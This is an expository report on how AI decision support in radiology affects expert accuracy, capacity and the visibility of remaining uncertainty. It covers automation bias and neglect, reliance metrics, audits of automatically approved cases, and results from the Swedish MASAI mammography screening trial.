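# How AI decision support affects expert performance and the visibility of remaining uncertainty

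## What decision support does and what a settled case can leave unknown

Decision support is software that informs an expert's decision while the expert keeps the final say. Radiologists use it when they read scans, and similar systems help court staff check claims, fact-checkers choose what to look at, and programmers review code. Buyers usually hope that experts will both get through more cases and get more of them right. Some cases stay doubtful even after an expert has settled them, and the patients, colleagues and others who act on the decision may be unable to tell which ones.

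### One scan under four arrangements

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman has had a cough for two months, and her family doctor orders a chest X-ray. It shows a faint shadow near the top of the right lung, half behind the collarbone. The shadow could be an early tumour or a scar from an old infection. A radiologist has to write a report that the family doctor will act on.

Suppose first that the hospital uses its software only for triage, sorting cases by estimated risk or difficulty to decide how much expert attention each gets. The software scores every incoming X-ray, and radiologists read the high scores first. This is already ordinary practice, and Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* lists choosing which scans to prioritise among radiologists' present uses of AI. In breast screening, a score can also determine whether one radiologist or two will read an image.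 But risk and difficulty are different, and a queue ordered by one does not track the other. A large, obvious tumour is high risk but leaves hardly any doubt. The woman's faint shadow may get a middling score and sit far down the list, even though a second opinion would help most with her image. A radiologist who can see the score also has an expectation about the image before she looks at it.

The hospital might instead use the software for evidence assembly, which means finding and arranging the material on which a decision rests. The software searches the woman's record and puts an X-ray from six years ago next to the new one, along with a letter about treatment for tuberculosis, each linked to the original. It offers no opinion about the shadow, but the old X-ray could nearly settle the matter, since a shadow that has not changed in six years is unlikely to be a tumour. *Epistemology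 Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) allows for this kind of help by separating systems that recommend an answer from systems that only supply information a person can use to refine her own. In *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the medical software company GigHz, its founder, the radiologist Pouyan Golshani, sees a need for better support in internal medicine, where the relevant facts may be scattered across notes, laboratory results and earlier visits. The danger is that a gap goes unnoticed. If another hospital holds the old X-ray and the software cannot reach it, the radiologist gets a tidy file with no sign that anything is missing.

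The software can also offer an opinion with an explanation, meaning the reasons or highlighted features it gives for its recommendation. It might label the shadow a suspicious nodule, outline it and note its irregular edge. This is the best case for explanations, because the radiologist can check the edge herself. The outline doesn't show how often similar shadows turn out to be cancer, and it may not show how the software reached its answer. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and do not reproduce the original computation.

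Finally, the hospital could let the software clear the scan. The woman's X-ray scores below a threshold, the software files a report that reads "normal", and no radiologist opens the image. This is automated approval, in which a case is settled on the system's output without expert review, even if someone signs it. It is no longer decision support, since the expert has lost the final say. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that a European certification of September 2026 allows the company Vara to issue breast-screening reports on normal exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. Approval can also become automated less openly, when someone signs hundreds of outputs a day without looking at the cases.

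A hospital would seldom clear everything this way. The usual proposal is selective automation, in which the system handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. This protects the woman as long as the software is unsure about her shadow. If it is confident and wrong, she loses the second judgement that even a hurried human reading would have provided, and that might have disagreed with the first. The first sign of the mistake may then be her return a year later with worse symptoms.

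Regulators have begun to consider a device's degree of autonomy as a separate risk. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach in which the agency's requirements would increase with a device's autonomy as well as its clinical significance. The FDA is seeking comment on the paper, which sets no policy.

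### What remains unknown when the case closes

Under any of these arrangements, a report eventually goes out and the case closes. Residual uncertainty is the chance that the decision is wrong even after the decision-maker has used the available information.

Some of a radiologist's doubt comes from missing information. A patient's earlier X-ray could remove much of that doubt, and so might her blood tests. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call such material contextual information in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. For a chest X-ray, it includes the treating doctor's reason for ordering the image, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. Radiologists normally have this information, but developers struggle to obtain it for training an AI system, partly because of privacy law. A radiologist and an AI system may therefore be unsure about the same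 image for different reasons.

Some uncertainty would remain even if the file were complete. A tumour and a scar can look the same on an image, and studying it for longer won't distinguish them. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive diagnostic test. Where a test does exist, doctors perform it selectively, depending on what the radiologist recommended. If the radiologist reports a normal result, doctors may not order the test that could show she was wrong, which makes mistakes harder to learn from.

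Whether a doubt is lasting or removable depends on the time and money available. A biopsy could make a lasting doubt about the shadow removable, but it means putting a needle into the lung. A repeat X-ray could do the same after a three-month wait. Residual uncertainty is therefore always uncertainty at the moment of decision. Evidence assembly can reduce the part that comes from missing facts. No fact available at that moment would remove the rest, so the most anyone can do is state it.

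Remaining uncertainty is visible if the people who rely on a decision can tell which cases are uncertain and roughly how uncertain they are, and hidden otherwise. A radiologist with the same belief about the same image could write either "no sign of tumour" or "probably an old scar, repeat the X-ray in six weeks". Only the second wording lets the family doctor prepare for the possibility that the radiologist is wrong. A general warning that the software sometimes makes mistakes does not help the doctor, because it applies equally to every patient.

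### Fewer mistakes, harder to find

A system that makes experts more accurate does not necessarily leave less to worry about, as simple arithmetic with invented figures shows.

In a hypothetical example, radiologists at one hospital read 1,000 scans without software and get 20 wrong. They mark 100 of the scans as doubtful, and 15 of the 20 mistakes are among these. Colleagues reread the marked scans and, we assume for simplicity, correct every mistake in them, which leaves five mistakes in the unmarked scans.

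Then the hospital installs software. The radiologists now get only 12 scans wrong, so their accuracy on first reading rises from 98% to 98.8%. But the software gives most images a reassuring score, which also makes the radiologists more confident. They mark just 20 scans as doubtful, and only 2 of the 12 mistakes are among them. Rereading corrects those 2 and leaves 10, twice as many as before, even though the first readings are more accurate. Unmarked reports have also become less trustworthy. About 1% of them are now wrong (10 in 980), up from about 0.6% (5 in 900).

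Decision support can also make mistakes easier to find without reducing their number. Suppose radiologists at another hospital make 20 mistakes in 1,000 scans with or without the software. Without it, they mark 100 scans as doubtful but do no better than chance, so those scans contain only 2 of the mistakes. With it, the 100 scans they mark contain 15. A trial that scored only the first reading would show no effect from the software, but colleagues who reread the marked scans would catch 15 mistakes instead of 2.

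Performance and visibility therefore need to be measured separately, and the usual measurements cover performance. Researchers commonly compare the errors of a human, an AI system and the two together on cases whose answers they already know. Ferrario and colleagues object that the resulting score is available only afterwards, so a decision-maker cannot use it to decide whom to trust on the case in front of her. They add that a good average can hide failures in particular groups of patients.

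Experience on the job does not reliably fill the gap. A doctor may catch a plainly absurd alert at the bedside, but for ordinary alerts she needs to know whether the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Sánchez observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population. Someone has to collect the outcomes and compare them with the system's stated confidence.

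### Too much weight and too little

Whether the software's output improves a decision depends on how much weight the expert gives it. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" for giving the output more weight than it deserves relative to one's own information, and "automation neglect" for giving it less than it deserves.

Suppose the radiologist, from the image alone, puts the chance of a tumour at 20%. The software flags the image, and past records show that it flags images with tumours four times as often as images without. If the flag and her own reading were independent evidence, she should move to 50%, because odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by four become even odds. The right figure is probably somewhat below 50%, since both judgements come from the same image and may rest on the same feature. Moving to 90% would be automation bias, while moving only to 22% would be automation neglect.

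Both errors concern how much weight a person gives the system's advice, and a single bad outcome does not prove either one. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the radiologist has nothing better to go on, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. A stronger sign of automation bias is that a person follows the system despite good evidence against its advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make this central to their definition in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and argue that the tendency erodes people's ability to control an AI system. This matters wherever a human is expected to catch the machine's errors.

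The idea comes from aviation. Airlines and safety agencies had automated more and more of the cockpit to reduce human error, and computers came to navigate and watch for faults as well as fly the plane. Psychologists working with NASA suspected that the new aids were also causing new errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two forms. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when people follow an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary signs.

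One of Skitka's experiments shows how researchers can distinguish these errors from ordinary lapses. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, report their position on a map and respond when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced such events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Missing one of those six counted as an omission error, and the students without an aid showed how many of the same events people miss anyway. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following these instructions counted as a commission error, because the students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not.

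Both errors can occur with the woman's X-ray. If the software outlines a harmless rib and the radiologist refers the patient for a biopsy without examining the X-ray properly, the radiologist makes a commission error. If the software marks nothing and the radiologist therefore misses the shadow, that is an omission error, which is harder to discover because there is no recommendation to question later. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats automation bias and complacency, meaning reduced vigilance around a machine that usually works, as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

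Automation neglect gets less public notice, perhaps because an expert who overrules a machine looks conscientious, but it can do just as much harm. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag leaves the patient no better off than she would have been without the software, which the hospital has still paid for. Warning people against one error can also push them towards the other. If radiologists are told to distrust the system, some will discount good advice along with bad. Partly for this reason, the researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have proposed giving some cases to the AI system, some to radiologists and only the remainder to both. In Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they name both automation neglect and automation bias as problems that come from merging the two readings into one process. Dividing the cases means radiologists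 have to weigh the software's advice less often, but the hospital must know in advance which cases the software can safely handle alone.

### Why radiology supplies so much of the evidence

Radiology has far more of these systems than any other branch of medicine. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, roughly three in four, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. None of the devices uses generative AI, so evidence about chatbots that advise doctors has to come from elsewhere.

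Golshani explains that radiology already had digital images, common file standards and systems that send each scan to the person who reads it, which gave developers somewhere to put their software. The same features help researchers, who can show old scans to many radiologists with and without an AI prediction and control exactly what each reader sees. Agarwal and colleagues add that radiologists often work remotely, so an experiment on a screen can come close to their normal job. Researchers rarely have such control when they study how surgeons or judges use advice.

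GigHz cautions that the device count does not show how many hospitals use the devices or whether patients benefit, and that the FDA does not regard its list as complete. Most entries reached the market without a new clinical trial. By Mesko's figures, 1,553 of the 1,614 went through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

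The lack of definitive tests also makes radiology a weaker testing ground, because researchers often have to judge radiologists' answers against the pooled opinion of several specialists. Agarwal and colleagues do this and state that accuracy in their experiment means agreement with that panel. The specialists might split three to two on an image like the woman's, and a yes-or-no answer key would not record their doubt.

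## How to tell extended capacity from hidden uncertainty

After a hospital installs software that helps read chest X-rays, its radiologists may sign more reports per shift, agree with the software nine times in ten and say in a survey that they trust it. A family doctor cannot tell from these figures whether a "normal" report is more reliable than before, or which reports deserve a second look. To find out, the hospital has to measure how well and how fast its radiologists decide, what they do with the software's advice, and how many of the remaining errors anyone could find.

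### Better than whom, and how fast

Augmentation means that an expert with AI does better than the expert alone. Synergy also requires doing better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show the difference. Crowdworkers trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% when they saw the AI's predictions, which is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone got 73%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone got 81%, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 90%, which is synergy.

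Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results of this kind from 106 experiments. To combine experiments that used different scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large improvement), so there was augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

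The average combines two very different results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule advice about it, which would explain the results for birds and hotel reviews.

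We can conclude little about any particular hospital from these numbers. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, and results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the augmentation result, so 0.64 may be too high. Their search covered only studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI.

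*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update by the same researchers for generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature, select studies and extract the numbers, and the October 2026 run covered 420 papers. The effect size was g = 0.53 for augmentation and g = −0.35 for the comparison with the better of human or AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so we can't conclude that synergy has become rarer. The pattern seems similar in medicine. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

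One objection is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of all 74 papers behind the 2024 results, found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants afterwards whether they had been right. Experiments with such feedback showed somewhat more synergy, but this evidence is tentative because nobody assigned feedback at random across the studies. The objection also matters less for a radiologist who seldom hears how her cases turned out, because her job resembles the experiments without feedback.

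If full automation is illegal or unsafe, a hospital must choose between a radiologist with software and a radiologist without it, so augmentation is the right test rather than synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a human may be worth keeping even alongside a more accurate AI if she prevents rare but very harmful errors. Many of the experiments recorded only a single accuracy score, which would not show this benefit.

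An accuracy score also wouldn't show whether the radiologist gets through more work. Capacity is the number of cases decided per expert hour at a fixed error rate. Suppose a radiologist reads 12 scans an hour and gets 5% wrong. With software she reads 18 an hour and still gets 5% wrong, so her capacity has risen by half. If she reads 18 an hour and gets 8% wrong, the comparison doesn't show that her capacity rose, because she could have sped up without software by taking less care. The rate for each kind of error should stay fixed too, because a radiologist who misses more tumours but raises fewer false alarms might have the same total error rate.

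AI support can increase capacity without improving accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone can miss its benefit. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people prescreened cancer patients for trials. Those working with AI were as accurate as those who reviewed the charts by hand, and took substantially less time.

Whether AI has extended experts' capacity depends on the error rate, which is harder to measure in a hospital than in an experiment where the researcher has the correct answers. If software files some reports without a radiologist, the hospital may not know how many of those reports are wrong.

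### Eight ways a decision can go

To tell how an expert used the AI's advice, a researcher needs to know what the expert thought before she saw it, because accuracy and speed don't show this. If the expert's first answer, the AI's advice and the expert's final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls these reliance patterns.

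| Expert's first answer | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A shared error stands |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The expert abandons a shared error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The expert wrongly holds firm |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The expert correctly switches |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The expert wrongly switches |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The expert correctly holds firm |
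| Right | Right | Wrong | The expert abandons a shared correct answer |
| Right | Right | Right | A shared correct answer stands |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the four patterns in which the expert and the AI disagree at first. They leave out the other four because, when both give the same answer from the start, nobody can observe whether the expert relied on the AI or on herself. From the disagreements they calculate two ratios:

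- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases in which the expert was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the expert correctly held firm ÷ all cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which would put both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance at 1. In an invented example, a radiologist disagrees with the software on 65 scans. The software is right on 40 of them, and she switches to its answer on 28, so her relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70. She is right on the other 25 and keeps her answer on 15, so her relative self-reliance is 15/25, or 0.60. The advice corrects 28 of her decisions and turns 10 correct ones into errors, a net gain of 18 correct decisions over working alone.

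The ratios describe the radiologist's behaviour, but the benefit also depends on how often the software is right when the two disagree. Suppose it had been right in only 10 of the 65 disagreements and the radiologist in the other 55. With the same ratios, 0.70 and 0.60, she would correct 7 decisions and spoil 22, so the software would do net harm.

Campagner and colleagues work out when such counts amount to synergy. In the simplest case, the expert never abandons an answer that she and the AI share, so her final decisions can differ from the AI's only where she kept her own answer despite its disagreement. She therefore beats the AI if she was right to keep her answer more often than she was wrong to. In the example, she was right 15 times and wrong 12 times, which puts her only three decisions ahead of the AI. She beats her unaided self if her correct switches outnumber her wrong ones,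 and here they do, by 28 to 10. The example meets both conditions, so it shows synergy.

Experts sometimes abandon a shared answer, and the general rule allows for this. Synergy requires both margins, here 3 and 18, to exceed the number of shared correct answers the expert abandoned minus the number of shared errors she abandoned. This condition comes from adding up the rows of the table, and it holds whatever the reasons for her choices.

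Campagner and colleagues apply this to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then decided again. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the two ratios are calculated from the counts they report.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
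| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, those of spinal X-rays and of endoscopies for ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The counts suggest that automation neglect caused the lack of synergy in those four, because clinicians wrongly held firm far more often than they wrongly switched to the AI's answer (238 times against 21 in the knee study, and 102 against 12, 649 against 75, and 350 against 61 in the others). Campagner and colleagues instead describe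 a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Campagner and colleagues suggest adding friction, for example by asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the advice. All seven studies already did this, and in four of them the clinicians' main mistake was sticking with their initial judgement.

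The largest gain, in spinal X-rays, rests on 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists on 12 images. In 16 of them, the orthopaedist dropped a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, which is odd enough to make the result hard to generalise. The study of colorectal lesions is much larger, with over 10,000 decisions, and used a real AI tool.

Both ratios are necessary because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice.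 But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that they got better at catching errors.

Measuring reliance in two steps requires people to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may anchor on their first guess. Asking for a first answer can also have the opposite effect and make people defer more to the AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people recruited online to predict which of 15 students would drop out of university. Participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted wrong predictions more often than those who saw it immediately. These were lay people with nothing at stake, and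 an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the reverse. Still, a hospital that measures reliance in two steps but shows staff the AI's advice immediately in practice can't assume that the ratios will carry over.

Another weakness is that most of the evidence on reliance comes from novices. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices.

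### What agreement and trust leave out

Hospitals can more easily record how often radiologists end up agreeing with the software, but radiologists with the same agreement rate can differ widely in accuracy. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven, an agreement rate of 70%. If she follows the seven correct ones and overrides the rest, all ten of her decisions are right. If she follows the three wrong ones and only four of the correct ones, four of her decisions are right.

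Agreement rates also include cases in which the AI had no effect. A radiologist and her software may agree on 90% of scans because those scans are easy. Spillner and colleagues observed that some participants often agreed with the AI because their own first answers matched it.

The switch rate removes this problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. But the rate doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. The radiologists in the invented example switched in 38 of 65 disagreements, or 58%. The rate would have been the same if 13 of those switches had been correct and 25 wrong, but the radiologists would then have made 12 fewer correct decisions with the software than without it, instead of 18 more.

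Asking people how much they trust the system is no substitute either, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, reported trust and agreement with the AI correlated at r = 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425 between what participants said about their reliance and how often they followed the advice, which still leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. Even a perfect correlation would only show that people who trust the AI more also follow it more, regardless of whether it is right.

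In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues propose measuring an AI system's influence, which they define as its capacity to change a user's mind, or her perception of a decision, through its output. Some of their formulas count how many recommendations led to a changed decision, and others compare beneficial changes with harmful ones. They applied the formulas to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but influence varied widely. The X-ray study had the highest influence index, 0.27, while clinicians reading knee MRI scans strongly tended to keep their first answer.

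Their definition of influence includes changes in confidence, which the two reliance ratios don't measure. Suppose the radiologist thinks the shadow on the woman's X-ray is probably a scar, but is unsure, and the software also classifies it as harmless. The radiologist doesn't change her answer, so the case counts as a confirmation and is excluded from both ratios. But she may delete the line in her report that recommends a repeat X-ray. If the shadow is a tumour, the software has caused no new error by the usual measures, but it has led her to leave her doubt out of the report.

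Such cases are common. In the colorectal study, the clinician and the AI had both been wrong from the start in 1,126 of the 2,090 wrong final decisions, so no disagreement prompted anyone to take another look.

### A thousand cases, twelve errors nobody saw

Automated approval makes the problem worse. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to report, and radiologists alone would get 50 wrong. The hospital lets the software approve the 800 scans it is most confident about and sends the other 200 to radiologists. The software gets 12 of its 800 wrong, and the radiologists, who now have the difficult cases, get 20 of their 200 wrong.

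Errors have fallen from 50 to 32, raising accuracy to 96.8%. The error rate is lower among the approved cases (1.5%) than among those the radiologists read (10%). But 12 of the remaining errors are in approved scans that no radiologist read, so no radiologist hesitated over them or added a cautious sentence to the report. The family doctor gets the same "normal" report for those 12 patients as for the other 788.

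A radiologist can misread a scan without marking it as doubtful. If she would have been confidently wrong about the same 12 patients, the hospital has lost nothing by skipping her reading, but if she would have marked most of them as doubtful, it has lost a warning. The totals of 32 and 50 are the same in both cases, so the hospital needs to know how radiologists would have read the approved scans.

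The gain in capacity also depends on what the hospital counts. If every scan takes five minutes, radiologists alone need about 83 hours for the 1,000 cases, or 12 cases an hour. With the software they read only 200 scans, so capacity appears to rise fivefold. But those 200 are the hard ones. If each takes ten minutes, the radiologists need 33 hours, and rereading 100 of the approved scans as a check adds about eight more. The hospital then completes 24 cases per hour of radiologist time, which is still double the old rate. Without the eight hours of checking, it could not estimate the error rate.

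### Looking for errors in approved cases

The easiest measure of visibility is the share of cases that the hospital approves without review, which is 80% in this example. This includes cases that someone signs without reading, and leaving them out makes the share look smaller than it is. The share doesn't measure how many of the unreviewed cases are wrong.

In a random audit, the hospital picks approved cases at random and has radiologists read them from scratch. If it picks 100 of the 800, each of the 12 errors has a 7 in 8 chance of being left out. The chance that all 12 are left out, and the audit finds nothing wrong, is about (7/8)¹², or 20%.

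A clean audit of 100 approved cases wouldn't show that the software makes no mistakes. It would show that the error rate among approved cases is probably below about 3%, because at a rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Three per cent of the 800 approved cases is 24 errors, twice the true number. Adding the radiologists' 20 errors gives 44, which is still below 50, so the clean audit does support the claim that accuracy hasn't fallen. It doesn't help the 12 patients whose cases were wrongly approved, since none of them was in the sample.

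Larger audits narrow the range slowly. The hospital would need to reread about 175 of the 800 scans to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 12 errors. To show that a rare, dangerous error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, it would need to reread about 3,000 scans and find no instance of it.

Small audits are common in research too. To check the AI agents behind *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from a different model family check another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no incorrect figures in the results extracted from 30 papers. By the same arithmetic, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers, and the rate could be higher if the auditing agent missed any. Vaccaro and colleagues call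 their own reviews a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

An auditor who sees the software's answer may go along with it, so the hospital should hide the answer until she has decided. The hospital can also test its reviewers with planted errors, which are cases with a known wrong output slipped into the normal queue, much as Skitka did in the flight simulations. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 12 real ones. At that rate, the hospital can estimate that there were about 20 real errors and that reviewers missed about eight.

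This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The hospital can only plant errors it has thought of, and reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual. Planting errors also doesn't work for cases that nobody reviews.

To check calibration, the hospital groups cases by the software's stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of cases the software got right. If the average confidence on the 800 approved cases was 99.5%, the hospital should expect four errors, and the actual 12 are three times as many. The gap between 99.5% and 98.5% matters to a hospital that uses these figures to decide how many scans to approve, even though it looks trivial when reported as a difference in accuracy.

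A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone find the doubtful cases. Suppose software is right on 95% of scans and reports 95% confidence on every one. Its confidence is accurate but gives no reason to reread one scan rather than another. Campagner and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. People need good separation to see which cases are uncertain and good calibration to see roughly how uncertain they are, and the family doctor has to receive this information in some form.

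Audits and calibration both need a correct answer to compare with, and for many X-rays none exists. This problem is worst when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor rereads 100 approved X-rays, of which one or two are wrong, and misjudges 2% of those the software got right. She will report about two false errors along with the one or two real ones, so more than half of the errors she reports may be her own. A panel of specialists would reduce the problem but cost several times as much.

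Later events can settle some of these cases. Screening programmes count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and insurers can count decisions reversed on appeal. These figures arrive months or years late and include only some of the errors, since a slow tumour may cause no symptoms for years and many people never appeal. A "normal" report also makes further tests less likely, so the software's misses produce less evidence than its false alarms. A hospital could correct for this by offering follow-up X-rays to a random sample of patients with normal reports, though this would cost money and expose patients to some radiation and worry.

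## Sorting mammograms for one reader or two

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers can later count many of the mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Women return for a new mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) every year or two, and cancer registries record the tumours that doctors find in between. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, used this follow-up to test whether radiologists in southwest Sweden could do far less reading without missing more cancers if software chose which mammograms needed a second reader.

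### Where the second reader goes

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In the Skåne region, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Either can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reading takes a lot of work for the few extra cancers it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for roughly every 2,300 extra readings.

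The MASAI investigators kept the second radiologist only for the mammograms that a program called Transpara rated riskiest. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 of the examinations that scored 10, so even the highest score does not mean that cancer is likely.

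The radiologists could also see the software's risk score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. The investigators told them to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to influence them, hoping that a low score would make them less inclined to recall healthy women and that a high one would make them less inclined to dismiss a tumour. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate, because a faint shadow deserves less concern among women with low scores, who very rarely have cancer. But radiologists who have seen the score can no longer check it independently.

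### Less reading and more cancers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. It assigned them after the images were taken, so neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group a woman was in. The sixteen radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

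*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
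| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it for the first 80,000 women. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which gives a saving of 4.6 months' work for one radiologist. The true saving could be smaller if the examinations that still need two readers take longer than average.

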